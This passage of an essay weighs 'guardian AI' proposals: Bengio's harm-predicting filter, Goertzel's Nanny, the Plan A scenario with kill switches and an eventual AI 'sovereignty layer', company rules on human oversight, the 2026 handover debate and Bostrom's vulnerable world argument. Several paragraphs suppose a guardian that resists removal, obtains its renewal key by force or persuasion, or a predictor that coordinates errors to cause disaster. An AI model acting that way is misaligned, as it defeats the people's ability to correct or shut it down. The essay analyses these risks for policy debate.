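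A filter then checks each answer before release. It compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 without an answer and 1 in 100 with one. Answering raises the odds about tenfold, which increases their natural logarithm by about 2.3. The filter would block the answer if the system's makers had set the limit at 2.

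Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster on purpose, a predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way. They assume that such predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in training favours them. As a rough illustration, if a disaster required 40 errors in the same direction, and each occurred independently with an even chance, the chance of all 40 occurring would be about one in a trillion. The theorem is more general but depends on the same intuition, which fails if a single cause can produce all 40 errors.

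If its assumptions hold, this proposal is the best answer so far to value drift, because the predictor has no values to drift. It does much less for the other assumptions. The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the predictor could still take a vaccine laboratory for a weapons plant. It does not cover deliberate misuse either. It also measures danger by the evidence available to the predictor, which may omit a hazard. The proposal requires that nobody has selected the observations to mislead the system, but a person hiding a weapons plant would be trying to do that. It specifies what the labelling of text must achieve but does not supply a finished method for doing it.

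The predictor also can't stop anyone by itself. Inspectors or robots would have to act on its predictions, and the proof does not show that this larger system is safe. If inspectors make the decisions, the predictor is an adviser they can overrule. Robots could instead act automatically whenever the predicted risk passes some level, but whoever sets that level would control the guardian.

### Time limits and reversibility

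Goertzel wanted his Nanny to hand over power within 200 years, but a guardian that ignored the date would be hard to remove. An expiry date would be stronger if the guardian stopped working unless people renewed it, for instance with a new digital key each year. This would be closer to Hurwicz's tyre-slashing device, because it wouldn't depend on the guardian being willing to leave. But the guardian might obtain the key by force or persuasion. And if people couldn't agree to renew it, the world would lose its protection on a date that weapons builders knew in advance.

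*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, is the fullest proposal for an arrangement that people could undo. The group presents its proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent AI systems from rapidly building better ones, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

Under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country regulates its own companies and the others verify what they do, so there is no single global regulator. Research data centres publish their methods, and companies in several countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders. Countries also limit economic growth to one doubling a year, which helps with the problem of unequal growth. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches the best human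 experts, and use it to work on alignment for as long as that takes.

The plan's most original feature lets each side destroy computing power that the other has built since the deal. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. If the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had when it began.

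This makes mistaken interventions much less terrible. A government that misread a sensor and pressed the switch would destroy many expensive chips, but it would not kill a city's people or put a ruler permanently in power. However, the other government would probably retaliate against the first one's data centres, and the treaty might not survive. Both governments would need to check a second source before acting, as people did to end the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

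Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why the switches matter so much. The world keeps building chips during the delay, so if the deal breaks down, the race to superintelligence will be far faster than it would have been without a deal. Kokotajlo thinks the racers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. This adds little to the danger for someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely, but it adds a lot for someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept the race slow.

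Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds and 60% if it collapses into a faster race. If the risk without a deal is 10%, signing makes people safer only if the chance of collapse is below about 9%. If the risk without a deal is 50%, signing makes people safer even with an 80% chance of collapse. So two people who agree about how fragile the deal is could still disagree about whether to sign it, because they have different estimates of the risk without it.

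The plan also can't go on for as long as it takes everyone to feel ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an unofficial account by a contributor, reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them. Chips and methods also improve, so a project that fills a huge data centre today may later fit in a university laboratory, where inspectors would struggle to find it. Treaties also fail. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, according to the account, and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026.

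For these reasons, Plan A eventually gives a good deal of power to AI. In Astral Codex Ten's account, people become very certain that their AI systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, and then give them the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This AI is a guardian with a narrower job than Goertzel's Nanny. It would need stable values and the ability to recognize a coup. After a disputed election, it might have to decide which of two people was the president.

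The guardian at the end of Plan A would come after years of study, with AI systems from rival companies and countries watching one another. That is much better than switching on a Nanny and only then finding out whether it works. But the plan's supporters do not claim it is safe. 80,000 Hours reports that its authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and supports the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

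### Human authority over the guardian

Some AI companies already train their models to accept human control, or plan to. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that present models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026 and not yet used in training, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

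If a guardian followed such rules reliably, people could repair almost any other fault in it. But the rules were written for assistants and agents, and they would be harder to apply to a guardian. A guardian that gives up on a task may miss a threat, while an office assistant that does so delays someone's work by an afternoon. A guardian would also have to accept shutdown from the right people and refuse it from a weapons builder who had stolen their password, so its makers would again have to keep such credentials secure.

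Anthropic's reference to the current phase is sensible, because people may have good reason to trust later models more. But somebody has to decide when that phase is over. If the guardian's advice strongly influenced that decision, the guardian would be helping to judge whether it still needed oversight.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever give up this authority. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their future agency and control "a terrible sales pitch".

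Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that these remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over "life-critical" decisions. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

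Amodei replied the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and "a terrible idea" to turn government over to AI. He doubted the long-standing claim by supporters of autocracy that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, but wrote that even if the claim were true, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

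He distinguished governing the world from doing a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His views on automating jobs were mixed, and he thought other companies largely shared them. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Anthropic told Mills that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Castro (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that the expectation of a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who expects it thinks it would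 be good. Some of the dispute probably came from confusing the expectation of a handover with support for one.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but a guardian AI falls on both sides of it. Finding and stopping a hidden weapons plant is a particular, life-critical job. An AI with standing power to do this everywhere without asking permission would also govern people, because it would decide what they may build. Someone who accepts Amodei's principle could still let an AI search for the plant, as long as an elected government decided whether to act.

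Wang's position has a difficulty too. In the same week that he rejected a handover, he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over an AI a thousand times more capable than people, Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'*. If he is right on both points, opposing a handover in principle won't be enough if the technology brings one about, so people should not build such an AI until they know how to control it, or should not build it at all.

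People could also lose authority without deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, because systems beyond their comprehension will run these fields. Ministers might keep the legal power to overrule a guardian but never use it, because they couldn't tell when the guardian was wrong.

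### The case for one guardian at full strength

Each of these proposals reduces the guardian's power, and the guardian's defenders can reply that the world may need all of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best argument for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people don't know how to uninvent a technology.

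Physicists could not have known in advance that nuclear weapons would need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some people would destroy a city if they could, whether from hatred, madness or a wish to extort money. Laws and punishments would deter most of them, but cities would not last long if even a few were undeterred.

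If one person in a million would use such a weapon, then in a world of eight billion, 8,000 people would. A police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. A country that refused to take part could shelter any number of weapons builders, so protection would have to be nearly perfect and worldwide.

Bostrom concludes that if there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, civilisation can probably survive only with far better preventive policing and far stronger global governance. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and human officers review anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this system. He warns that such powers could support a permanent tyranny, and that even preparing the system carries a risk. He argues that the danger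 of a black ball counts in the system's favour, and that people must weigh this against the dangers the system creates.

A guardian AI could do the same work without millions of officers, and perhaps with less intrusion, since a machine can delete information that turns out to be harmless. An online forum proposal from the 2020s for a "Guardian AI" also justifies the risk by arguing that the alternative is worse. On this view, a guardian only has to fail less often than it prevents disaster. Even one with serious faults could meet this break-even condition.

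Supporters of a single guardian can add that the other proposals carry much the same risks. A net of guardians could go to war with one another. A weak guardian could miss a decisive weapon. A treaty could collapse when it is most needed, and human overseers could be bribed or act too slowly. Plan A's supporters accept roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe because they think the alternatives are worse, which is the same argument made for a single guardian.

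### The pluralist reply

Pluralists, who would rather spread power among many people and systems, can accept much of Bostrom's argument and still reject the single guardian. His argument supports protection that covers the whole world and leaves weapons builders no safe haven, but several bodies could provide this by cooperating, as national police forces do.

How reliable a single guardian must be depends on the alternative. In the earlier example, a guardian that removed 90% of a yearly risk of 0.2% was better than no guardian if it failed less than once in about 560 years. If the alternative is several weaker guardians that remove only 60% of the risk and add 0.02% a year of their own, the total risk is 0.1% a year, and the single guardian must fail less than once in 1,250 years to beat them. These figures are illustrative, and someone who believes in black balls would say that weak guardians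 remove far less than 60%.

Building a guardian could also start the war the guardian is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to sabotage any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. A country building a guardian with authority over everyone would look very much as if it were making such a bid, whatever its intentions.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports outside evaluators and a slower pace, but warns that oversight must not become concentrated in a few companies, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Relying on a single guardian would concentrate oversight even further.

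Pluralists also argue for starting with several guardians because that choice is easier to reverse. People can still combine several guardians into one if they turn out to be too weak, but may never be able to divide a single guardian that turns out to be bad. This argument doesn't hold if the first black ball arrives before people have time to combine the guardians.

By 2026, 15 years after proposing the Nanny, Goertzel was arguing for decentralised development, in which many people and organisations build advanced AI so that no single company or government controls it. This addresses the risk of capture, one of the weakest points of his original design. But it is in tension with two of his earlier arguments. Spreading powerful AI widely could make it easier for people to do great damage with few resources, which was one of his reasons for wanting a Nanny. It would also produce many rival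 AI systems of roughly equal strength, the situation in which he had said Omohundro's warning about power-seeking applied.
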